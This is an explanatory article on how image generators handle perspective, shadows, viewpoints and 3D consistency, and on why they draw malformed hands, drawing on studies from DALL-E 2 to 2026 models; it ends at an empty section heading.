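In a pinhole camera, light from each point in the scene travels in a straight line through a small hole and lands on a flat sensor. If a point is X metres to the right of the camera's axis, Y metres above it and Z metres in front of the hole, its position in the finished picture is

x = fX / Z,  y = fY / Z

Here we measure x and y from the centre of the picture, and f is the focal length in pixels. Suppose f is 1,000 and the camera is 1.5 metres above a straight, level road, with a kerb 3 metres away on each side. Ten metres ahead, the kerbs appear at (−300, −150) and (300, −150). Thirty metres ahead, they appear at (−100, −50) and (100, −50). If we extend the two kerbs, they meet at their vanishing point, (0, 0).

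All parallel lines that recede from the camera behave this way. A point that starts at (X₀, Y₀, Z₀) and moves s steps in the direction (a, b, c) appears at

x = f(X₀ + sa) / (Z₀ + sc)

As s grows, the starting position matters less, and x and y approach fa/c and fb/c respectively. These limits depend only on the line's direction, so the kerbs and the top of a shopfront have the same vanishing point if they run in the same direction.

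Suppose the top edge of the shopfront runs parallel to the road, 5 metres to the right of the camera and 4 metres above it. In the image, the edge should pass through (500, 400) at a distance of 10 metres and (250, 200) at 20 metres, and reach (0, 0) when extended. If an image model draws the far end at (250, 240) instead, the extended edge passes 80 pixels above the vanishing point, though the shopfront might look normal by itself. A real roof can also slope, so the test only works for edges that are parallel in the scene.

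Shadows obey a similar rule. The light source, a point on an object and the shadow of that point all lie on one straight line, and a pinhole camera turns straight lines into straight lines. In the picture, a line from the shadow through the object point therefore leads to the image of the light. All such lines must meet there, even if the meeting point is outside the frame. (If the light is behind the camera, the lines have to run from the object through its shadow instead.)

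For example, suppose the sun is ahead and to the right, so that its image is at (500, 500). Three posts stand on the road, each 1.5 metres tall like the camera:

| Distance ahead | Top of post | Tip of shadow |
|---|---|---|
| 6 metres | (0, 0) | (−500, −500) |
| 8 metres | (−250, 0) | (−700, −300) |
| 15 metres | (200, 0) | (125, −125) |

The lines from the shadow tips through the tops of their posts all pass through (500, 500). If a model draws the last shadow tip directly below its post, at (200, −125), that line becomes vertical. It then crosses the other two at different points, (200, 200) and (200, 300), so no single sun could cast all three shadows. The test needs at least three lines because two nearly always cross somewhere.

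### Early tests on DALL-E 2

Farid (2022), in *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, applied these rules to OpenAI's image model DALL-E 2. In pictures of kitchens, the lines between floor tiles met at consistent vanishing points to within a few pixels. The countertop edges were parallel to the tile lines, so they should have led to the same points, but they didn't. Farid found this pattern in all 25 kitchens. In 25 pictures of three cubes on a sunny pavement, the shadows generally looked plausible at first glance, but none of the pictures had shadows that a single light could have cast.

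Reflections in mirrors were even harder to get right. Lines that join points to their reflections are all perpendicular to the mirror, so they should also share a vanishing point. Farid generated 25 pictures of a toy dinosaur and its reflection, and in all but three the reflection was obviously disconnected from the scene. He suggests this is because reflections are rarer in the training images.

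A second study, Farid's *Lighting (In)consistency of Paint by Text* (2022), measured lighting from the shading on spheres. The direction a sphere's surface faces is known at every pixel, so its shading shows where the light comes from. Farid summarised the lighting on each sphere in nine numbers. The typical values for 50 DALL-E 2 pictures of a concrete sphere in a garden were close to those for 50 photographs (R² = 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match). Spheres within the same generated picture matched each other less well (R² = 0.54 to 0.69).

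This suggests that DALL-E 2 had learned how light usually falls in gardens but didn't keep the lighting consistent within each picture. But the two sets of R² values aren't quite comparable, because the first used medians, which smooth out differences between pictures. Farid also had no photographs of several spheres together, and slight differences in material would have weakened the match in those too.

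Farid describes the structures and shadows in DALL-E 2's pictures as "locally consistent, but globally inconsistent". A photomontage of well-drawn parts would have this property, but so would a picture based on a roughly correct depth map. Training also does little to remove small errors in geometry. Shifting one end of a countertop by ten pixels changes only a small part of the picture, so it adds little to the average error in estimating noise. Human ratings may not help much either, since people are poor at noticing inconsistent shadows, reflections and perspective.

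### Recognising generated pictures by their geometry

Drawing lines by hand is too slow for large numbers of pictures. Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, trained classifiers to tell generated pictures from real ones using only their geometry. They collected 400,000 indoor and 125,000 outdoor photographs, had other networks caption them, and gave the captions to image models. They used pictures from one of these models, Kandinsky 3, to train three classifiers:

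- The first receives outlines of objects and their shadows.
- The second receives the straight line segments in the picture.
- The third receives a perspective field, which another network estimates from the picture. It gives each pixel's orientation relative to the horizon and the vanishing points.

None of the three geometric classifiers receives colours or textures, which matters because generated pictures often contain subtle pixel traces unrelated to geometry. To exclude pictures with obvious traces, Sarkar and colleagues first trained an ordinary classifier on the pixels. They then tested the geometric classifiers on pictures that the pixel classifier couldn't tell apart, and on others that it got wrong.

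Across all the test sets, the geometric classifiers had areas under the ROC curve of 0.72 to 0.97. On the pictures where the pixel classifier did no better than chance, the best results were 0.82 for indoor scenes (from line segments) and 0.84 for outdoor scenes (from perspective fields). The classifiers also worked on pictures from DALL-E 3, Adobe Firefly, PixArt-α and Stable Diffusion XL, but not on those from DeepFloyd. The line and perspective classifiers tended to flag the same pictures, while the shadow classifier often flagged different ones.

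These results show that the geometry of generated pictures differs from that of photographs, but a difference isn't necessarily an error. Most of the real outdoor photographs came from datasets of street and driving scenes, in which the horizon is often at a similar height. A classifier could rely partly on horizon height, or on generated rooms being tidier or more often seen from the front. Sarkar and colleagues found that simple statistics of this kind did identify generated pictures better than chance, though less well than the trained classifiers. Their classifiers also remained accurate on 1,000 recent photographs from other sources. They traced which regions influenced the classifiers' decisions, and their examples include chairs with shadows from different lights and ceilings with distorted perspective. Real errors therefore probably account for much of the result, but the scores don't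 measure what share of pictures contains an error.

Sarkar and colleagues contrast their findings with the evidence that depth can be read from image models' activations, and conclude that the models don't fully translate this information into accurate pictures. Bhattad, who worked on both Sarkar's study and the one that extracted depth maps from StyleGAN, makes the same contrast in *What do Generative Image Models Know?*. The two findings are compatible because activations can be precise enough for a linear probe to recover which wall is farther away, yet much too imprecise to align the edges of the ceiling and the floor.

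### Newer models and attempted repairs

More recent models also make vanishing-point errors. *ControlVP* (Okumura, Shiohara and Yamasaki, 2025) shows buildings from DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6.1 whose parallel edges don't converge at a single vanishing point, and the same error in a frame from OpenAI's video model Sora. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the errors are.

Okumura and colleagues then trained an addition to Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 50,024 images of London with known vanishing points. A user marks where the edges of a building should run, and the model redraws only the area around them. Training adds a penalty when edges pointing towards a vanishing point are stronger or weaker than in the real photograph. The corrected buildings followed their vanishing points better than those from rival methods. This counts somewhat against a suggestion by Sarkar and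 colleagues that accurate perspective may require a new kind of architecture, because Stable Diffusion can draw the edges correctly once a user has marked where they go. However, working out where they go is the harder part of the problem.

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spatially Consistent Image Generation*, trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate the geometry itself, as four maps alongside each picture showing depth, surface orientation, object regions and outlines. The processes that generate the picture and the maps exchange information through self-attention. On prompts that asked for three to five kinds of object in one place, GPT-4o judged the new system's picture more physically consistent in 47.7% of comparisons and the original model's in 15.7%, with ties in the rest. Like Kim and colleagues' earlier experiment with depth, this suggests that ordinary generation doesn't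 make full use of the geometry available to the model. However, GPT-4o is a doubtful judge of geometry, and the new system also had extra training on 542,000 pictures selected for their appearance.

None of these studies tested the leading generators of late 2026. Vision Banana's depth scores don't measure the geometry of generated images, because they come from existing photographs.

### Following instructions about space

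In *GenSpace*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can arrange a scene as a photographer would. Their benchmark has nine groups of prompts, 1,800 in total, including requests for the "back view of a fox" and for two objects 1.5 metres apart. To score a picture, they used several vision networks to find the objects, estimate their distances and orientations, and rebuild the scene in three dimensions. An orientation earns full marks if it is within 30 degrees of the request and none if it is off by more than 45 degrees. For distances, the limits are 33% and 44%.

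Wang and colleagues tested FLUX.1-dev and GPT-4o in May 2025. *SpatialFusion* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) later added Qwen-Image. The last column gives the percentage of pictures for which the automatic score agreed with human labels.

| What the prompt specifies | FLUX.1-dev | Qwen-Image | GPT-4o | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera's view of one object | 40.4 | 54.6 | 59.4 | 87 |
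| Direction in which one object faces | 31.1 | 50.0 | 62.7 | 86 |
| Camera's view of two objects | 12.3 | 19.9 | 25.0 | 86 |
| Position from the viewer's perspective | 63.4 | 63.8 | 94.6 | 96 |
| Position from another object's perspective | 13.2 | 10.0 | 21.2 | 73 |
| Arrangement, such as back to back | 19.4 | 20.2 | 19.1 | 56 |
| Difference in size, in metres | 29.2 | 25.8 | 30.5 | 65 |
| Distance between objects | 30.7 | 33.2 | 41.3 | 71 |
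| Distance from the camera | 32.0 | 20.2 | 35.2 | 66 |

GPT-4o almost always placed one object correctly to the left of another, or behind it, when the prompt described the scene from the viewer's perspective. It usually failed when the prompt described the relation from the other object's perspective. For example, if a prompt asks for a dog on a person's left and the person faces the viewer, the dog should be on the right of the picture, but GPT-4o often put it on the left. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model defaults to using positions in the picture.

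This is a failure to convert between viewpoints, but it may have happened while the model was processing the prompt. Another comparison supports that possibility. Models often confused an object's left and right views, but made far fewer mistakes when the prompt said which way the object should face, even though both descriptions can call for the same picture. The models could evidently draw the required view, so drawing the wrong one doesn't show that they lacked the geometry.

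The distance scores are worse than they look. The prompts specify gaps of 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 metres. A model that always left 1.2 metres, whatever the prompt, would fully satisfy the prompts for 1 and 1.5 metres and so score at least 50, whereas GPT-4o scored 41. Wang and colleagues likewise found that changing the requested measurement had little effect on the picture. The models might still represent relative depth well, since that doesn't require representing how large a metre is in the scene.

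Qiu and colleagues looked for the source of such failures in systems that combine a language model with a diffusion model. They froze the language model and trained a small network to predict a depth map from its activations, but none of the predicted maps matched the intended scene. They then added a module that generates a depth map from the prompt and passes it to the diffusion model. The resulting system outscored GPT-4o on GenSpace. OmniGen2, the model they started from, had averaged 31.7 on the three tasks about views and orientation, compared with 49.1 for GPT-4o. The explicit depth map probably helped, but they also trained the system on prompts about orientation, position and measurement, so some of the improvement may come from that training.

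### A 3D shape from a 2D model

The tests so far have each used a single picture. In *DreamFusion*, Poole, Jain and colleagues (2022) used an image model to build objects that can be viewed from any side. They started with a neural radiance field (NeRF), a small network that takes a position in space and returns a colour and a density (how opaque that position is). To draw a picture from a chosen viewpoint, a renderer follows the line of sight for each pixel and combines the colours and densities along it. The network's weights θ therefore define one three-dimensional object.

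The weights are random at first. At each step, the method renders a picture I from a random camera position, adds noise ε to it, and gives it to Imagen, a text-to-image diffusion model from Google. Imagen estimates the noise as ε̂, given the prompt. The method then changes θ in the direction opposite to

average of w(t) · (ε̂ − ε) · ∂I/∂θ

The difference ε̂ − ε indicates how the picture should change to look more like an image that matches the prompt. The last factor converts this into changes to the object, and w(t) sets the weight of each noise level. Imagen stays fixed throughout and had learned only from pictures and captions.

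After many such steps, a prompt for a squirrel can produce a squirrel that looks convincing from many angles. The views are consistent because they all come from the same NeRF, and Imagen only has to assess one picture at a time. The result therefore doesn't show that Imagen represents the squirrel's shape independently of viewpoint.

An object can satisfy that assessment without having the right shape, as a flat board with a squirrel painted on it does when seen from the front. To prevent this, Poole and colleagues sometimes render the object in plain white under a random light, so that only the shading shows its shape. Imagen's estimates then push the surface towards a rounded body. This is reasonable evidence that the model connects shading with surface shape, which is a form of viewer-centred geometry.

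### Why animals get several faces

Objects made this way often have a face on more than one side, a failure known as the Janus problem after the two-faced Roman god. It arises because the prompt "a squirrel" stays the same as the camera moves, and pictures of squirrels are more likely to show a face than the back of a head. When the camera is behind the animal, Imagen's estimates therefore push the NeRF to add a face there too. The method doesn't compare this view with the front, so it doesn't detect that the animal already has a face.

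The bias towards front views comes from the image model and its training pictures. *Zero-1-to-3* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion mostly draw chairs facing forward when the prompt is just "a chair". But the optimisation makes the bias worse. Suppose a model shows the face in 80% of its squirrel pictures. Ordinary generation would still show the back in one picture out of five. DreamFusion's objective is mode-seeking, so it favours highly probable pictures and doesn't have to reproduce the full range. The optimisation can therefore produce a face at every camera position, which raises the share of faces from 80% to nearly 100%.

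An image model with perfect knowledge of squirrels might therefore still contribute to the problem, since a front view is a good picture of a squirrel wherever the camera is. One remedy is to specify the view in the prompt, for example by adding "back view". This depends on the model following the instruction, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored only 31 on GenSpace for requested camera views, compared with about 25 for drawing one of the four sides at random.

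But the optimisation can't fully explain these failures. From the side, a squirrel with two faces has a nose pointing each way, and a good image model should treat that picture as unlikely. El Banani and colleagues suspect that such shapes survive for the same reason Stable Diffusion confused chair legs in their matching test. If a model encodes an ear only as "ear, on the right", the same ear can be part of one face when seen from one side and part of a second face when seen from the other. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect because they did not examine a failed 3D object.

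### Learning to turn the camera

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion to draw an object from a new viewpoint. They rendered more than 800,000 3D models of objects, each from 12 random positions. During training, Stable Diffusion received one view of an object, along with the camera's rotation and movement, and learned to remove noise from another view of the same object.

They tested it on scanned household objects that were not in the collection. One measure, PSNR, compares each pixel with the true view. If we convert the scores to a typical pixel error, the new model was off by about 12% of the full brightness range, compared with 36% for the best of three rival methods. On more complex scenes of 20 objects, its error was about 30%, compared with 40% for the best rival. The model also produced plausible new views of ordinary photographs and impressionist paintings, although its training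 had used only 3D computer models.

Liu and colleagues conclude that large diffusion models have learned "rich 3D priors" from flat pictures. The transfer to paintings partly supports this, since the knowledge of how painted objects look must have come mostly from the original training. But Liu and colleagues also say that the original model doesn't explicitly encode which points correspond in different views. The fine-tuning supplied that information through millions of rendered pictures. They did not report training the same network from random weights, which would have shown how much the original training contributed. Comparisons with rival methods can't show this either, because those methods were quite different.

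Even the fine-tuned model produces different shapes and surfaces when it generates the same unseen side of an object several times from different starting noise. This variation is reasonable, because one photograph can't determine what the back of a chair looks like, but it means that two views generated separately may disagree.

### Matching one object across views

In the matching test where Stable Diffusion fell behind as the change of angle grew, El Banani and colleagues paired the points whose activations were most similar, without fine-tuning or a probe. Across all the models they tested, those that did well on one single-view task almost always did well on the others, with correlations above 0.82. Correlations among the matching tasks were much lower. Accurate depth in one picture is therefore a poor guide to whether a model's activations will identify the same point from another viewpoint.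 They describe the representations as "view-consistent, not 3D consistent", and suggest that a model may store a series of separate views of an object, or may just have learned very good features for images.

Stable Diffusion's errors in matching points on a model eagle complicate this reading. The eagle had mostly turned within the plane of the picture, as if someone had rotated the photograph. This kind of turn hides nothing and doesn't change any depths, so matching the points doesn't require knowing what the eagle's hidden sides look like. At least some of the errors must come from activations that depend on a part's position or orientation in the picture.

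*Feat2GS* (2024) argues that depth estimation and matching are both incomplete tests. It instead converts a model's activations into a three-dimensional cloud of small coloured blobs and checks whether the blobs look right from a new camera position. This method can examine shape and texture separately.

### Video generators

A video often shows one scene from many positions, so training a network to predict video rewards consistency between views more than training on separate images does. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* tests for this consistency with a probe on frozen networks. The probe receives activations for four frames and predicts each frame's depth, the camera's movement, and the 3D position of every visible point. It must place all the points in the first frame's coordinate system, which requires combining the views into one scene.

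The table gives errors on two datasets: CO3Dv2, videos in which the camera circles an object, and DL3DV, large, cluttered scenes. The numbers are useful only for comparison within a column. Fast3R is a specialised network trained to predict 3D points from several pictures.

| Network | Points, objects | Points, scenes | Depth, objects | Depth, scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (separate frames) | 0.559 | 2.814 | 0.209 | 0.534 |
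| V-JEPA (video, not a generator) | 0.439 | 1.576 | 0.214 | 0.613 |
| CogVideoX (video generator) | 0.485 | 1.748 | 0.231 | 0.608 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 (video generator) | 0.391 | 1.306 | 0.196 | 0.445 |
| WAN 2.1, 14 billion parameters (video generator) | 0.284 | 1.051 | 0.151 | 0.323 |
| Fast3R | 0.262 | 1.379 | 0.145 | 0.514 |

WAN 2.1 came close to Fast3R on objects and beat it on scenes. Fast3R had an advantage only on objects, because its training had included the object videos but not the scenes. The gap between depth and shared geometry was especially clear for DINOv2. On scenes, it had a lower depth error than V-JEPA and CogVideoX, but by far the highest error for points in common coordinates. DINOv2 processes each frame alone, so only the probe could relate the frames to each other.

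Larger models weren't always better. The 14-billion-parameter version of WAN had 23% less point error than the 1.3-billion version, but it was also trained on more data. CogVideoX was slightly worse with 5 billion parameters than with 2 billion. Extra training on 3D tasks improved a version of CogVideoX on scenes but made it slightly worse on objects. In all the video generators, the best activations came from the middle layers when the input contained a little noise.

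The probe was applied to networks as they processed real videos, in which the moving camera supplies much of the evidence about shape, so its results don't show that WAN keeps a scene consistent in the videos it generates. The reference answers also came from another network, VGGT, and covered only surfaces visible in at least one frame. The probe therefore demonstrates geometry shared across several views, which is more than a separate depth map for each frame but less than a complete shape with its hidden sides.

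This comparison included no still-image generators, for which the evidence of view-independent geometry is much weaker. *Zero-1-to-3* shows that Stable Diffusion is a good starting point for learning such geometry, but the matching errors suggest that the original model had little of it in a directly usable form. DreamFusion's successes are mostly evidence of viewer-centred geometry, because the NeRF makes the views agree. The errors in perspective and shadows show that even the viewer-centred geometry is approximate in the models tested.

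## Why do image models get hands and other jointed structures wrong?

The six-fingered hand is the best-known mistake of image generators. Related mistakes include a second thumb, fingers that merge with the cup they hold, a knee that bends sideways and a third arm. As with errors in shadows and perspective, each small part usually looks fine but the parts fit together incorrectly. Most viewers notice a sixth finger at once, while errors in shadows and perspective are easier to miss.

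### From BigGAN to late 2026

Bad hands didn't stand out until generators could draw most other things well. This probably happened in late 2018 with BigGAN, a GAN that could draw every ImageNet category. Earlier GANs either drew only one kind of picture, such as faces, or drew everything badly. By 2020, hobbyists training anime character generators were collecting datasets of hands to fix the problem. Complaints multiplied after Stable Diffusion was released in 2022, because its faces were usually good but its hands often ruined the picture.

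Researchers then began to label such errors. *ArtifactLens* (2026) compares the labels in five collections of generated pictures, and some kind of hand error is the most common in all five. In one collection, abnormal hands account for 63.0% and abnormal feet, the next most common error, for 8.0%. *Detecting Human Artifacts from Text-to-Image Models* (2024) covers SDXL, DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, and reports that many errors occur at the extremities of the body. These collections show which body parts go wrong most often, but not how common errors are in generated pictures overall, because their compilers chose what to include.

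Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences*, measured how often image models make anatomical errors, using 500 prompts written by a language model. The prompts covered individual body parts, meaningful gestures, body parts that touch each other, people handling objects, and full-body poses. Human judges found anatomical errors in 97.5% of the pictures from SDXL (released in 2023) and 45.2% of those from FLUX.1-dev (released in 2024). The error rate depends heavily on the prompts. An automated judge found errors in 41.7% of FLUX's pictures for these prompts, but only 22.3% of its pictures for captions from an existing dataset of acrobats, dancers, actors and people in costume.

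The evidence on the newest generators is thinner and comes mostly from companies. Meow Apps (2026), a software developer, gave the generators of December 2026 four prompts, including one for a barista pouring latte art, and made one picture per prompt with each. In another version of this comparison, Meow Apps calls hands "solved", even for the budget models of 2025. One picture of an easy hand per model can't reliably reveal an error that occurs in one picture out of twenty, but it shows that ordinary hands no longer fail routinely.

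IMG.LY's *Benchmark* also treats simple hands as a solved problem, so it uses a harder prompt, a hand holding a glass sphere with all five fingertips visible and the room reflected in the glass. An automated judge checks four things, two of which concern the fingers. Stable Diffusion 1.5 did much worse than the other 14 models, which made 42 pictures between them. Of those, 13 got full marks and 29 scored 3.8 out of 5, the score a picture would get for failing one check. The published scores don't show which check failed, so the fault may often have been in the reflection.

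Errors persist where bodies touch, overlap or take unusual positions. In *When Composition Doesn't Add Up*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed people 600 pictures that Midjourney, Imagen and FLUX had made from deliberately complicated prompts, each involving several interacting things. Most participants found no defect in about 6% of the pictures of people and hands (18 of roughly 300) and about 45% of the pictures of objects and scenes (136 of roughly 300). Participants could also object to blur or a computer-generated look, so these figures don't measure anatomical errors alone.

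Draw Things, which makes an app for running image models, reports that anatomy still comes out wrong in complex scenes. One of its prompts asks for a woman doing a headstand with a cat asleep on her feet and a child stacking blocks on her stomach. Everypixel's *GPT Image 2.0 Production Benchmark* (2026) lists crowd scenes among that model's weak points. Interlocked hands are similarly hard because ten fingers alternate and each hides part of its neighbours.

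### Many poses and few complete views

*HandEval* (2025) gives a common explanation that hands are complex and usually fill only a small part of the picture. Even if each finger could only be straight, half bent or folded, one hand would have 3⁵ = 243 poses and a pair would have 59,049, without counting changes in either hand's position or orientation.

Parts of a hand are also often hidden from view. A hand around a cup may show four fingers, and a fist seen from the side may show only a thumb and one knuckle. Photographs of normal hands therefore show anything from no fingers to five, and captions seldom include the reason. Small hands are even harder for a model that works on latents. With a compression factor of 8, a hand 64 pixels wide spans 8 cells of the latent, so four fingers side by side are each two cells wide.

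Hidden fingers and small size don't fully explain the errors, because a model trained on large, fully visible hands also makes them. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model on 5,000 photographs of single hands against a white background. The model produced some hands with missing fingers and others with six to eight.

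In *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a face-generating latent diffusion model on 5,050 photographs, each showing a hand with exactly five fingers. They then used a detector to count the fingertips in the model's pictures. The model drew the wrong number in 11% to 16% of them, depending on the generation method, and another 2% to 18% were too distorted to count. So a model can get the number wrong even without being trained on partly hidden hands.

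Variety of pose may still matter, because fingers are open in some such photographs and closed in others. Fu and colleagues also trained models on pictures that never contained two objects of the same kind. The error rate was 0.6% to 3.8% for flat triangles, squares and pentagons, and 5% to 10% for realistic mugs, apples and clocks. They conclude that counting errors increase as the thing drawn gets more complex. This is plausible, but the model trained on hands had only a sixth as many training pictures as the other two, which could also explain its higher error rate.

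### Are viewers just stricter about hands?

People who draw often say that hands and faces are difficult because viewers quickly notice anything odd in them but miss most mistakes in a landscape. Perhaps image models draw everything about equally badly, and people only notice the hands. This is partly true, since people also tend to overlook perspective errors like those Farid found in DALL-E 2's images of kitchens.

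But the same explanation predicts that faces should look as bad as hands, since people are at least as sensitive to faces, and generated faces have usually looked better. StyleGAN's faces were hard to tell from photographs, and when people could tell, it was usually from an earring or the background. When hobbyists trained BigGAN and an anime generator on cropped pictures of hands, the hands remained flawed although the faces were fine. Stable Diffusion also drew faces better than hands. In one informal test, DALL-E 3's faces were about as bad as its hands, but the tester had asked for particular emotions, which is harder than asking for a believable face.

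Image models probably got faces right before hands because faces are more regular. Most portraits show two eyes, a nose and a mouth in nearly fixed positions. The direction of a hand and the number of visible fingers vary more from image to image.

Automated counts also show that the errors don't depend on how closely people look, because the fingertip detector used by Fu and colleagues applies the same standard to every picture. However, no similar count exists for most of a landscape. Hands get closer scrutiny than trees, but they also have to meet a stricter rule, since an extra finger makes a hand wrong while an oak can have an extra branch and still be normal. A model that placed parts equally accurately everywhere would therefore get hands wrong more often than trees.

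### Plausible patches and no count

The theory that Kamb and Ganguli developed for small convolutional networks gives a precise account of how extra limbs could arise. It starts from the best possible denoiser. Suppose a noisy picture z is a mixture of a clean picture x and random noise ε:

z = a·x + s·ε

As generation proceeds, a rises towards 1 and the noise strength s falls towards 0. If the clean picture must be one of the training pictures x₁, x₂, ..., the estimate with the smallest average squared error is a weighted average of them:

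estimate = Σ wᵢ xᵢ,  with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖z − a·xᵢ‖² / 2s²)

Suppose there are only two training pictures, at squared distances of 2 and 4 from z. When s² is 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If s² falls to 0.25 and the distances stay the same, the weights become 0.98 and 0.02. As s² keeps falling, the nearer picture's weight approaches 1, and the process ends in a copy of that picture.

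A convolutional network can't compute this estimate, because each pixel depends only on a window around it and the same rule applies everywhere. Under these limits, the best estimate for a pixel p compares the window around p with every training patch q of the same size, taken from any place in any training picture:

estimate at p = Σ w_q · (centre pixel of q),  with w_q proportional to exp(−‖z near p − a·q‖² / 2s²)

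Distant parts of the picture can end up matching patches from different training pictures. Kamb and Ganguli prove that, if the process converges, every pixel in the result equals the centre pixel of the training patch that its surroundings most resemble. A six-fingered hand can meet this condition because any small patch of it shows a fingertip, some skin or the gap between two fingers, all of which occur on normal hands.

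They tested the theory on small pictures of clothing and other subjects, not on hands. Besides the three-legged trousers, the networks and the formula both produced tops with three arms and shoes with two toes. Measurements on the networks suggest why. The window is large at first but shrinks to less than about 5 pixels in the late stages. If two regions are farther apart than that, the network then has no information about how many legs the picture already has when it determines whether each region becomes a trouser leg. This can produce an extra leg only if the number of legs is still undecided by then, since the earlier, larger windows would cover more of the garment.

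The theory also suggests why faces are easier. On a set of aligned portraits, one version of the formula took patches only from the same position in the training pictures, while another took them from anywhere. The first was a better match for a U-Net, a network that can combine information from the whole image and so determine where each pixel is. The U-Net drew more orderly faces than a ResNet, whose window covered at most 17 by 17 pixels of a 32 by 32 picture. If eyes are always in the same two places, a network can draw exactly two of them without counting. A hand can be anywhere in the frame, so position helps much less.

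Self-attention lets a network use distant parts of a picture when it generates each region, so it should reduce such errors. The local formula fitted the network with self-attention less well than it fitted the purely convolutional ones. It still fitted that network much better than the formula that copies whole training pictures did (a median r² of 0.77 against 0.48), and some of the network's pictures were as incoherent as the predicted mosaic. Kamb and Ganguli did not count limbs, so their comparison doesn't show whether self-attention reduces these errors.

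### Does the architecture cause the locality?

In 2025, Lukoianov and colleagues replied that the small windows come from the training pictures and need not come from the architecture. As *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) describes, they calculate the windows from the covariance of the dataset, a table of how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. If Σ is this covariance and the average picture has been subtracted, the best linear denoiser, known as a Wiener filter, multiplies the noisy picture by

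W = a·Σ (a²·Σ + s²·I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. Each row of W gives the weights of all the noisy pixels in the estimate of one clean pixel. Lukoianov and colleagues use these rows to choose which pixels to compare with the training pictures.

For example, suppose two pixels each have a variance of 1, and a and s are both 1. If their correlation is 0.9, as it might be for neighbours, the best estimate of one pixel weights its own noisy value by 0.37 and the other's by 0.28. If the correlation is 0.1, as it might be for distant pixels, the weights are 0.50 and 0.03. Distant pixels get little weight even though the design doesn't exclude them. If the noise variance falls from 1 to 0.01, the weight of the neighbour with a correlation of 0.9 also drops, from 0.28 to 0.04. Kamb and Ganguli measured this same shrinking of the window.

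*Beyond the Estimate* (2026) concludes that data statistics can explain locality that others had attributed to architecture. If convolution were the only cause of malformed hands, replacing it with a transformer should fix them. But a transformer trained on the same photographs may also learn to give distant regions little weight if the locality comes from the data. This would fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that Stable Diffusion 3 depends on distant regions mainly near the noisy beginning of generation.

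A model's architecture still affects what it generates. In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) made small changes to a standard denoiser and got very different kinds of new pictures, many of them highly unrealistic. They conclude that originality depends on both the architecture and the data. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) derives similar patch matching for diffusion models that work on discrete tokens, again by assuming a local window and the same rule at every position.

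The amount of training data may matter too. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) predicts that diffusion models trained on limited data will produce pictures that are coherent locally but not as a whole. If so, larger datasets should make parts of a picture agree over longer distances, which would fit the improvement from Stable Diffusion to the generators of 2026. But newer generators also have more parameters, better captions and different architectures, so we can't tell from the improvement how much the data contributed.

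Covariance alone can't explain why the limit is five fingers, because it describes only how pairs of pixels vary together. Whether a hand already has five fingers depends on many pixels at once, so a network that learned only pairwise relations couldn't represent it.

### Samples between two poses

Aithal and colleagues propose that diffusion models sometimes produce outputs that fall between two kinds of training example. They call this mode interpolation, where a mode is a cluster of similar examples. In their simplest experiment, they trained a model on 50,000 numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3. Of the 100 million numbers the model then generated, a small share fell between the clusters, where there were no training examples.

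The explanation again involves the best possible denoiser. Consider just the clusters at 1 and 2, and suppose that the noise is weak and each cluster is very narrow. The best estimate of the clean number from a noisy number z is then approximately

estimate = 1 + 1 / (1 + exp(−(z − 1.5) / s²))

With s = 0.1, the estimate from the exact formula almost jumps, from 1.01 at z = 1.45 to 1.99 at z = 1.55. The trained network's estimate rises more gradually, so it may be near 1.5 when z is near 1.5, and the sample can stay in the gap. When Aithal and colleagues replaced the network with the exact formula, no numbers ended up between the clusters. More training data made such numbers rarer, and moving the third cluster from 3 to 4 made them rarer in the widened gap.

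They then trained a model on small black-and-white pictures with three columns. The first column could contain a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, and any column could be empty. About 5% of the generated pictures had two copies of the same shape, which never happened in training. Averaging the pixels of a picture with a square near the top and one with a square near the bottom would give two faint squares, but the generated squares were solid, so the interpolation can't be between pixels. Aithal and colleagues therefore examined the activations at the network's narrowest layer. In a two-dimensional map of these activations, pictures with two squares lay between those with a high square and those with a low one. They made the map with t-SNE, which can distort distances, so this evidence is only suggestive.

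An extra finger could arise similarly. If the index finger points slightly left in one group of photographs and slightly right in another, a generated image that falls between the groups might show the finger in both positions. Aithal and colleagues proposed this as a hypothesis but did not show that the six-fingered hands lay between two poses from the training photographs.

At every step of generation, a diffusion model's noise estimate implies a prediction of the finished picture. The study found that this prediction fluctuated more for hands with the wrong number of fingers. On 130 manually labelled pictures, a threshold on the fluctuation could remove 80% of the wrong hands and keep 81% of the others. A sample between two modes would fluctuate like this, but so might any hand that was hard for the model to draw.

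The evidence on extra denoising steps is less favourable to the hypothesis. In the experiments with numbers, more steps made interpolation rarer. Fu and colleagues likewise found that increasing the steps from 25 to 100 with a simple method reduced errors in the flat shapes from 3.5% to 2.3%. But wrong finger counts rose from 13.0% to 14.6%, while the share of hands too distorted to count fell from 18.1% to 10.6%. Some of those distorted hands may have become clear enough to count but had the wrong number of fingers. A slower method with 1,000 steps had the fewest wrong counts, at 10.8%, but it also adds fresh noise at each step, so the number of steps may not be the reason.

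Local patches could also explain the repeated squares, since the model might independently generate a square in each of two distant parts of a column. Researchers could test the two explanations by training a model on hands in only two poses and varying how much the poses differ. Mode interpolation predicts that extra fingers will appear where a finger is in one pose or the other, and will become rarer as the poses differ more. Under the patch theory, an extra finger could appear wherever the surrounding patches fit together.

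### Is a representation of the hand missing?

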